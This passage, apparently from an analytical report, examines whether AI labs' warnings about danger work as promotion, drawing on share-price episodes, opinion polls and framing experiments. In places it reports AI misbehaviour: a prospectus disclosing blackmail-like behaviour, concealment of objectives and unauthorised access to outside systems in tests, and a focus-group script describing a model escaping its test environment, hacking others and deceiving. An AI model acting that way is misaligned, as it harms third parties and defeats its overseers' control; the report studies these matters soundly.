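OpenAI's cancellation ought to be a good test of the promotion claim, because a cancelled product is harder to dismiss as marketing than a speech is. But OpenAI was also announcing a failure, so any fall in price could reflect disappointment with its work as easily as fear of its model. OpenAI had no listed shares, so any reaction would have had to appear in the share prices of companies with large stakes in it, such as SoftBank and Microsoft, and those prices depend on much else. It is unclear whether they moved because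 of the cancellation, so the case is not evidence for or against the promotion claim.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic, a company known for its warnings, went public in November 2026. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms the figure and calls it a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and the company received the other $79.4 billion, before fees. Anthropic announced two days later that the banks managing the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to about $93.5 billion.

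These investors had received Anthropic's prospectus, a document that American companies must publish before they sell shares to the public. It appeared on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The best-known passage reports concerns, some from within Anthropic, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints the whole sentence, which is more guarded than the headlines because it says the danger arises if developers lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

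In more concrete passages, Anthropic disclosed that its models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and were getting better at concealing their objectives. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, also reports that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, and notes a warning that capabilities may advance faster than the safety measures meant for them.

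Investors bought the shares after receiving this warning, but that does not show that the warning attracted them, or even that it did no harm. Anthropic would have printed it whether it attracted investors, put them off or made no difference to them. Securities law requires companies to tell buyers about important risks, and buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves one out. Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, so no competent lawyer would have let the company omit the subject.

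The warning was also old, so anyone who might buy or refuse to buy shares because Anthropic fears its own technology could have learned of that fear years earlier. And investors were buying the whole company, including its growing revenue and enormous computing bills. They had no identical company without the warning to compare it with, so we can't tell from the $81.3 billion what the warning was worth.

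We can learn a little more from the wording, because Anthropic had some choice about it. Mills reports that Anthropic went further than any company in modern history, with a risk section of 69,800 words against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and got the opposite impression, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger quite a lot, and tries to sound like a normal company. Much of the length is repetition and standard legal language, so Mowshowitz's reading is the better guide to what the company wanted to emphasise.

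Anthropic apparently thought that stressing capability in its filing would sell more shares than stressing danger. According to Mowshowitz, the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the company says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals without it. The campaigner Max Tegmark, quoted by DMNews, accuses Anthropic's leaders of hypocrisy for publicly warning that such self-improvement could cause extinction while describing it to investors as a competitive advantage. The same fact about AI can thus serve as a danger claim for one audience and a capability claim for another.

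Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November. They opened at $111.50, dropped to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the same exchange, fell 2.3% that day. Stan reports that American indexes reached seven-month lows because of worries about AI.

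Anthropic's 17% gain on such a bad day was about normal for a first day of trading. The economist Jay Ritter, who keeps the standard records of American share sales, finds an average first-day rise of nearly 20% since 1980. A first-day rise measures how far the banks set the price below what the public would pay, and they usually set it low so that the sale succeeds. The gain was not a reaction to the warning, which had been public for more than three weeks when the banks set the price.

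It also shrank quickly. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the shares fell to about $89 the next day. By the weekend, people who had bought at the opening price were down 20%, while those who had paid the offer price were still up 7%. Vanguard, a large investment firm, found that most of its clients who choose their own shares had not taken part.

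Other news had made it a hard month for an AI company to go public. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia amid a scandal, and the election of a Congress that included opponents of data centres. The first day's trading valued Anthropic at over $1.3 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that people had expected earlier. Anthropic's warnings could have lowered the valuation in some ways and raised it in others, and the total doesn't separate these effects.

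The warnings put the sale at risk, but it went ahead. After Coxon resigned, David Sacks demanded that the sale be paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, and Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to Amodei about the danger to the financial system.

### Winners and losers

The table compares the episodes. In the September row, the American prices are from late morning and the European prices are from early trading, so both may have changed by the close.

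| Message, and when it became public | Shares that fell | Shares that rose | Wider market | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilots fail and investors are overexcited (15–18 August 2025) | Palantir, Arm, Nvidia; Microsoft and Meta slightly | No clear winners | S&P 500 −0.6% on 19 August | Short seller's attack on Palantir; wait for Powell's speech |
| Citrini's story of mass unemployment (22 February 2026) | American Express, DoorDash, IBM | No clear winners | S&P 500 about −1% on 23 February | New tariff; Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
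| Leaked draft about Mythos (26 March 2026) | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | No clear winners | S&P 500 down more than 1.5% on 27 March | War with Iran; rising oil price |
| Official announcement of Mythos (7 April 2026) | Software and security companies, on 9 April | Nearly everything, on 8 April | Large rise on 8 April | Ceasefire with Iran |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown (12 September 2026) | Nvidia, Intel, AMD, SK Hynix, ASML, SoftBank | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Chip index almost −6% on 14 September | Oil above $108; bond yield of 5%; expected rate rise |
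| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled (28 September 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The model's failure was itself bad news for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's shares begin trading, with the warning long public (19 November 2026) | AI shares in general | Anthropic, by 17% | Nasdaq Composite −2.3% | Nvidia scandal; new Congress |

The table suggests that investors sold different shares depending on how a message presented danger. They sold shares in companies that AI might displace after the Citrini memo and the Mythos draft, which presented danger as proof of what AI can do, and shares in chip suppliers after Amodei presented it as a reason to slow down.

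AI's capabilities alone may explain the first half of the pattern. In early February 2026, Anthropic released a tool for legal work with no alarming message, and shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers, fell by about 16% in a day. CrowdStrike's shares also fell, though by less, after the release of Claude Code Security. Warnings about powerful AI seem to hurt such companies in the same way as advertisements for it.

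Chip suppliers' shares fall whenever investors expect fewer orders, whatever the reason. Nvidia lost 17% on 27 January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek made investors think that good AI might need fewer chips, and fell again that August, when they heard that customers were getting little for their money. Microsoft and Meta, which are large buyers of chips, also slipped in August 2025, because they had already spent heavily on AI that now looked disappointing, but they rose in September 2026, when a slowdown looked likely to save them money.

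None of the listed companies clearly gained because a warning had made AI sound powerful. The frontier labs might have gained this way, but Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until after all of these warnings, and OpenAI's still don't. This leaves the evidence weakest for the companies that critics accuse of profiting from fear.

Only four episodes support the pattern. The first half rests on the Citrini memo and two Mythos episodes, which concern the same model. All three fell within seven weeks, when investors were already anxious about Anthropic's products. The second half rests on a single Monday. Even if the four episodes were independent and each had a 50% chance of fitting the pattern by luck, all four would fit one time in sixteen. The real odds of a coincidence are higher, because the pattern was drawn from these same episodes and because some episodes can be classified in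 more than one way. Amodei called for a slowdown after alarming demonstrations of what AI could do in cyberattacks, so his essay could also have been classified as proof of capability, and the pattern would then have predicted a fall in different shares.

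## What surveys show about worry and use

Americans worry about AI more than they did in 2021, and they use it far more. We would expect both changes if warnings worked as advertising, but also if AI had become much better, because better AI gives people more reason to use it and to worry about it.

### Concern and use since 2021

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

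Nearly all of the rise in concern happened within eight months. Concern stood at 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and at 52% the next summer, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question was worded differently, but the jump came later, between two surveys with the same wording. The open letter calling for a pause, the extinction statement and GPT-4 all came out in the spring of 2023, when millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time, so we can't tell from the timing whether the warnings or the products worried people. In surveys of about thirty countries by the polling company Ipsos, the share of people who felt nervous about AI products also rose, from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

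Overall concern about AI in Pew's surveys has been flat since 2023, but two age groups moved in opposite directions, and their changes roughly cancel out. Concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* shows a less steady trend. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Americans were not clearly more worried in 2026 than in 2023 on either measure.

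Use of AI has kept growing. When Gallup first asked workers about AI, in 2023, 21% used it in their jobs at least occasionally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By August 2026, Gallup put the figure at 53%, though only 16% used AI every day. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of adults used chatbots. NBC News (2026) asked registered voters about their attitudes toward AI and their use of it.

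| Pollster and question | Latest sample | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | 37% (2021), 52% (2023) | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 3,270 adults, May 2026 | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| NBC: the risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 1,000 registered voters, February–March 2026 | – | 57% |
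| Pew: ever use a chatbot | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | about a third (2024) | 49% |
| NBC: used a platform such as ChatGPT in the past two or three months | 1,000 registered voters, February–March 2026 | 53% (August 2025), 48% (December 2025) | 56% |
| Gallup: use AI at work at least a few times a year | employed adults, August 2026 | 21% (2023), 45% (August 2025) | 53% |

Some of these comparisons are rough because the polls questioned different groups of people. NBC's earlier figures come from CNBC polls of all adults, not just registered voters. In 2024, Pew asked its chatbot question only of people who had heard of chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*.

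Businesses and AI companies also report growing use of AI. The Census Bureau found that fewer than 5% of American businesses used AI in autumn 2023 and about a quarter did by late 2026, although it broadened its question in between. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

Concern about AI and use of it are both higher than in 2021, but concern jumped first and then levelled off, while use at work more than doubled. Even if the two had risen together every year, that would not show that worry caused the use, because AI's abilities also improved throughout and employers bought it for their staff. Use might have grown even faster if nobody had worried.

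National totals also can't show whether the people who worry about AI are the same people who use it. If 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI and 49% use chatbots, anywhere from 1% to 49% of adults could be in both groups.

### Do worried people use AI less?

Individual survey answers mostly suggest that people who use AI more worry about it less. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup and Microsoft survey of people in 37 countries, those who used AI more often generally trusted it more, felt better about it and expected more good from it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, described the link between frequent use and lower worry as very strong, but could not tell which caused the other.

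The United States was one of only three countries in that survey, with Egypt and Palestine, where negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones. The Netherlands, Canada and Britain also ranked near the top for worry. This doesn't contradict the pattern among individuals, because frequent users can be less worried than other people even in a country where almost everyone is nervous. The survey's measure of trust was also narrow, covering only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information. Someone can trust a chatbot's recipes and still fear what later AI systems will do.

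In the United States, the relationship between worry and use depends on which groups we compare. The figures below come from a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, who asked people what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. The figures for Asian adults cover English speakers only.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
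| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 11% |
| Men | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 24% | 30% |

Richer people use chatbots more and are more hopeful about AI. Younger people also use chatbots more, but they are more pessimistic about AI. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, so at least 14% do both. Women are more pessimistic than men. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely to use a chatbot, and that gap has since closed, but men are still more likely to use one daily (27% to 20%).

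People who have heard more about AI seem to be more hopeful about it but no less worried. Among those who had heard a lot, 29% expected AI to be good for them personally, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. But 31% of each group expected it to be bad for them. The difference was that fewer of those who had heard a lot were unsure. Earlier research is also mixed. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites one study in which people familiar with AI trusted it more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier.

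People may keep using something they consider harmful because they get the benefit themselves while everyone shares the harm. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots made them more productive, and only 5% said chatbots made them less productive.

Some kinds of worry do seem to keep people from using chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) covers the 51% of adults who never use them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of this group, concern about personal information for 54%, and doubts about accuracy for 45%. Counting those who called it a minor reason, about 40% of all adults avoid chatbots at least partly because of privacy. Extinction was not among the five reasons Pew listed, so we can't tell from the survey whether anyone avoids chatbots because of it. People also don't always judge their own motives well, and "not interested" could cover a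 dislike of the whole industry.

Pew and Gallup recruit standing panels, so some members have probably answered these questions more than once, but the published trends compare whole samples. Linking each person's answers over time would show whether people use AI less after they become worried, or worry less after they start using it. Even then, something else, such as a new job, could change both worry and use.

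### Use at work and the fear of falling behind

A worker who hates AI may still use it every day because their employer requires it, and Gallup's workplace figures include that worker alongside enthusiasts. Gallup asks employees whether their employer has integrated AI, not whether it requires them to use it. In the second quarter of 2026, 47% said their employer had integrated AI, up from 41% a quarter earlier, and another fifth didn't know, according to Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that workers were most likely to use AI when it suited the way they worked and their employers supported it. Support can mean anything from a free subscription to an order to use AI, so these surveys can't separate willing users from reluctant ones.

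Pew's figures suggest that compulsion can explain only part of chatbot use. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. If about 60% of adults have jobs, these people make up about 23% of all adults, so more than half of chatbot users don't use them for work. About four in ten adults use chatbots to look things up, and up to a quarter use them for fun, which few employers require.

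Estimates of use at work also vary with the question. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports a Pew finding that 21% of workers use AI in their jobs. Gallup's figure is 53%, but it includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

Pressure to use AI can come from the job market as well as from an employer. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics. In her case worry increases use, but the worry is about unemployment, and it doesn't make the product more likeable.

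Some evidence suggests that this pressure has grown. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Over roughly the same year, AI use at work rose from 45% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) to 53%. Fear of replacement could have driven some of that increase, but people could just as easily have started worrying about their jobs after seeing what AI could do at work.

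### Whom people believe

Americans have little trust in the companies that build AI or in the politicians who might regulate them. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, as The Next Web reports, and 67% had little or none in the government's ability to regulate it. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence over lawmakers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of 2,140 adults polled in late September trusted neither party to handle AI well.

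In a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. This was mainly because people doubted AI scientists' prudence and thought their work was having unintended consequences.

This distrust could make a warning more or less believable, depending on who gives it. Someone who thinks AI researchers are careless already agrees with part of what the warnings claim, and may readily believe a researcher who resigns and calls former colleagues reckless. The same person may dismiss a warning from a chief executive whose company is still building AI.

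None of these polls asked whether people consider the companies' warnings sincere, and pollsters seem to have neglected that question. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, the former technology executive Steve Dowling calls the warnings part fundraising, part self-justification and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives think the warnings reflect real concern. We can't infer which view the public takes from its low trust in companies. People who distrust a cigarette maker will doubt its claim that smoking is safe but may well believe its admission that smoking kills.

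People's support for AI regulation seems to depend more on how risky they think AI is than on how much they trust technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Those who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more strongly, while trust in technology firms made no clear difference. Respondents also chose between pairs of hypothetical policies. A policy that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first, and the gap was wider among people who thought AI was risky.

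Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the features of the policies, not people's worry, so a general liking for regulation could explain some of the link between worry and support for regulation. Still, worry is linked more consistently to that support than to avoiding AI, at least among the American groups that Pew compared.

### Which risks worry people most

How people rank AI's risks depends heavily on how pollsters ask about them. When Pew asked in 2024 about several concerns separately, about two-thirds of Americans were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and just over half about job losses. Fox News instead asked voters in an April 2026 poll whether AI helps or hurts in different areas (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Voters were most negative about privacy, where 63% said AI hurts and 13% said it helps, followed by job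 creation (56% to 21%) and the national economy (42% to 27%).

A poll that asked for people's single biggest concern produced a different ranking. In RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% lost jobs. Electricity ranked first partly because the poll offered it as an answer, in two separate options.

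Extinction can look like a leading concern when pollsters ask about it alone. In September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those asked, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73% (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). That is slightly more than the 71% who told Pew in June that AI would mean fewer jobs.

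The two figures measure different things, though. Pew asked people for a prediction, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were about something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it. *Perception Gaps* cites a 2023 study in which most Americans worried more about concrete problems such as lost jobs than about existential risk. People can fear extinction when a pollster mentions it but seldom think of it otherwise. When Pew asked what technology the words "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

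Loss of control is harder to rank. About eight in ten adults in Labow's poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. The most defensible ranking of everyday worries probably has misinformation and jobs near the top, extinction lower down, and loss of control somewhere between. But no poll described here measured all four worries among the same people with the same wording.

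Offering a middle answer affects how many people appear positive about AI. Pew let people say they were "equally concerned and excited", and 37% did, while 52% gave a negative answer and 9% a positive one. NBC offered no middle answer, and 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. The questions and samples differ, but the negative shares are close while the positive shares are far apart. Many of the people who choose the middle answer may therefore lean towards AI when they have to pick a side.

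The size of the partisan gap can also depend on how a question is worded. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Labow found a similar gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thinking AI was developing too fast.

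People also judge AI differently according to what it does. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found more support for AI that assists people, as in medical diagnosis, than for AI that replaces their judgement or threatens their rights. In an earlier Pew survey, 44% of Americans expected AI to improve medical care, but only 23% expected it to improve how people do their jobs. A poll about "AI" in general combines opinions about whatever kind of AI each person has in mind, which is usually not the kind the extinction statement was about. Artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the 251 studies.

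## Experiments that test warnings on the public

In survey experiments so far, warnings about extinction have made people rate AI as more dangerous. There is little sign that warnings make people want to use or buy more of it, but few researchers have asked, because most were studying worry and support for regulation.

### Extinction and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either extinction, present harms such as biased decisions, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite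 real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Reading the extinction headlines mostly did not make people less worried about AI's present harms, as would be expected if talk of extinction distracted them from those harms. The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested.

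One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In the larger third experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, with an uncertainty range of roughly −0.2 to 0.4. A fall as large as the one in the second experiment therefore seems unlikely, though a small one is possible. Respondents could also give both dangers top marks, so the ratings don't show how a legislator with limited time would choose between them.

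Participants rated how likely AI was to cause a given harm or be capable of causing it, so higher "capability" in these results means that AI seemed more dangerous, not better at tasks people pay for, such as writing reports. In the second experiment, participants also said how powerful they thought AI was, which is closer to what the promotion claim is about. The article focuses on distraction and doesn't discuss those answers, but the data are public.

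### Fear, hope and regulation

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford that compared fearful and hopeful warnings. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the risks, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

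The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which may have weakened its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance, so they don't establish the claim in a summary posted beneath Roniger's account that hope creates more support for regulation. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

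Roniger also looked for the reasons behind these effects. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, as did people who thought regulation would work. That belief may be how the hopeful article persuaded its readers. This part of the analysis is weaker because Roniger randomised the articles, not the readers' feelings or beliefs. Each tone also had only one article, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Roniger admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses and advises caution.

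Every article in this experiment called AI potentially very powerful, and every one increased support for regulation. So calling AI powerful doesn't cancel out a warning, at least among ordinary Americans asked about a regulator. Roniger didn't ask whether the articles also made people keener to use AI.

### Jobs, children and extinction

A person can believe a warning and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

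Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, and the study had no control group that saw no messages, so a low rank does not show that a message failed to persuade. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 30% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 20%. The extinction message would lose nearly every comparison even though it persuaded a fifth of the audience. The result is therefore compatible with the findings of Hoes and Gilardi and of Roniger, whose readers became more worried about extinction.

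A single badly written message can also lower a theme's average score. Without the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", the mental health theme would have averaged about neutral.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI. They wrote the test messages themselves and presented the test as confirming their earlier conclusion that extinction messages fail. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish for those messages to come last. They plan to use worries about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

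That plan may not avoid promoting AI. "AI will take your job" is a claim about capability as well as danger, and an employer may hear it as a way to save on wages. In Chen's model, where investors want insurance against being replaced, this kind of warning also makes AI shares more attractive. Warnings about harm to children seem less likely to promote AI, since even a weak chatbot can give a teenager terrible advice.

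### Use, purchases and subsidies

The most useful experiment for testing the promotion claim is about electricity. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to receive a positive message, a negative message or no message about AI's effect on the environment. They then asked the participants about regulation, subsidies, products and future use.

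The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The negative text warned that if all Google searches used AI, they would use as much electricity as Ireland. The table shows how far each message moved the average answer compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
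|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over a traditional one | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Planned change in chatbot use over six months | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
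| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1 (not significant) |

The negative message did not measurably raise any of the last four numbers, though some should have risen if warnings worked as advertising. It clearly reduced planned chatbot use. It also seemed to reduce support for subsidies, but the subsidy result disappears when the analysis leaves out background characteristics such as age and earlier AI use.

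Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". This fits the results for thermostats but not those for chatbots. The likely reason is that the negative text mentioned ChatGPT and Google searches and had nothing to do with household appliances, so it gave people no reason to avoid an AI thermostat.

The positive message had a less selective effect. It discussed energy in buildings, yet it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. This supports Bender and Hanna's suspicion that the label "AI" lets one product benefit from the reputation of another, although here the effect came from praise rather than a warning.

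A warning about extinction might work differently for two reasons. The text about electricity contained almost no capability claim, since using as much power as Ireland doesn't make a machine seem brilliant. It also gave readers a personal reason to cut back, because each question they ask a chatbot adds a little to the harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a danger claim alone doesn't attract customers, but much weaker evidence about a danger claim that makes AI sound superhuman. It also measured only intentions, in a survey that paid 75 cents and didn't require anyone to buy a thermostat.

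Other experiments also found that people respond less favourably to AI after reading about its dangers than after reading about its benefits. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a study from before ChatGPT, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about developing, funding and banning AI. Those who had read that AI would bring social progress supported it more than those who had read that it was a Pandora's box. Seeing pictures of menacing film robots made no difference to their support.

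*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) tested how framing affects trust in AI. In the first experiment, 862 Germans read a news-style article that stressed either AI's progress or its risks, and those who read about progress trusted AI more. In the second, 868 Germans talked to a chatbot instead, and talk of progress increased trust only indirectly, by reducing fear. The effects were modest in both experiments.

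### Whether danger makes AI seem more capable

A warning can promote AI to customers only if it makes them think AI is good at something they want done. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, one of which said that AI's capabilities might "soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Before and after reading, the participants answered questions that included whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years and whether it would replace human experts.

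Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data. The readers' answers about AI's overall effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed their views than if it had not, and their views became more negative. Their combined answers about AI replacing human work were seven times more likely if the packet had made no difference. So the readers came away thinking that AI was worse for society, but apparently not that it was better at work such as a doctor's.

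This result counts against the promotion claim, but less than it appears to. The combined measure mixes questions about AI's competence with questions about whether people would prefer an AI doctor or teacher. If the packet made AI seem more competent but less welcome, the changes could cancel out. The answers about competence alone were too uncertain to show whether this happened. The study also compared the same people before and after reading, rather than randomly chosen groups.

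Hou and colleagues added the packet mainly to check that reading could change opinions at all. Their main experiment randomly assigned 718 other people to read neutral explanations that described AI in either human-like or plainer terms. Critics often say that phrases such as "how they think" hype AI, but the wording had little or no effect on almost all the opinions measured. A writer who wants to warn people without promoting AI should probably worry more about what the warning claims than about whether it describes AI in human-like terms.

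### Who gives the warning

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, attributing each text to either a scientist or a news article. The choice of messenger affected only one of their many outcomes, the preference for an AI fridge. That is a little surprising, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans have a low opinion of AI scientists. Neither messenger was selling AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a warning from the head of an AI company.

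*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more suitable design. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each saw one mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post was attributed to an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI system. Participants then rated its credibility, their fear of AI and their trust in it. The public record contains the raw answers but no findings. With about 106 people per source, the experiment can reliably detect only fairly large differences between sources, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

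The best evidence on how Americans react to company heads comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in which liberals and conservatives recorded their reactions to a script arguing for safety rules. The July script included the argument that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

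In August the script replaced the three executives with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering after that.

An incident is probably more persuasive than a chief executive's opinion, but these focus groups can't show by how much. Engagious didn't assign the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It was also looking for a story that would build support for safety rules. If Engagious is right, the warning that worked best also showed that the model was capable, since a weak model could not have broken out and attacked anyone.

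### Before-and-after surveys

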